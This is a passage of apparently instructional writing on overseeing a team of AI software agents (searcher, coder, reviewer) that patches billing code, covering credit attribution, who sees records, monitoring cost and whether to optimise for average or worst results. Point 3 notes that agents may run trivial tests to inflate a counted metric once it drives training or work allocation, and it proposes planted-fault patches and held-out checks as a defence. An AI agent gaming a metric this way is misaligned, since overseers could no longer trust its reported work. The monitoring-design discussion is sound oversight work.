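1. What can the operator attribute to a single agent? On the billing team, a log shows whether the reviewer ran the tests, but not how much the searcher's manual contributed to the patch. If replays are possible, the operator can swap in a different manual and see whether the patch still works. If not, it can measure the searcher and coder together and keep a separate record for the reviewer.

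2. Who should see the result? The overseer needs individual records to find and repair faults. Teammates need only what helps them do their own work, so the reviewer should see which manual the coder used but not a ranking of agents by tokens saved.

3. What follows from the result? An operator who only reads the test log can tolerate a crude count of test runs. Once that count affects training or decides which agent gets more work, agents may run trivial tests to raise it. The operator should then reward bugs caught in patches with planted faults, and keep some of those patches out of training to check that the improvement is real.

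4. What does the monitoring cost? The bill includes false alarms and interruptions as well as tokens. Watching everyone may be unnecessary. In teams of software agents long before language models, Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, showed that a simple scheme could detect teamwork failures correctly and completely while watching only key agents. On the billing team, the reviewer is the natural one to watch, since every patch passes through it. The operator can store the other logs and read a random sample, and should compare the price of anything more elaborate with that of a smaller team.

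5. Does the mean or the tail matter? If one bad patch can stop all billing, the operator should choose the design with the better worst results, even at some cost to the average. If it generates five patches and a reliable test picks one, it should favour the design with the better best results. Either choice requires an estimate of the spread between teams. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 25 against 60, the operator needs about 33 separate teams under each design, so a pilot with a handful of teams can't settle the matter.
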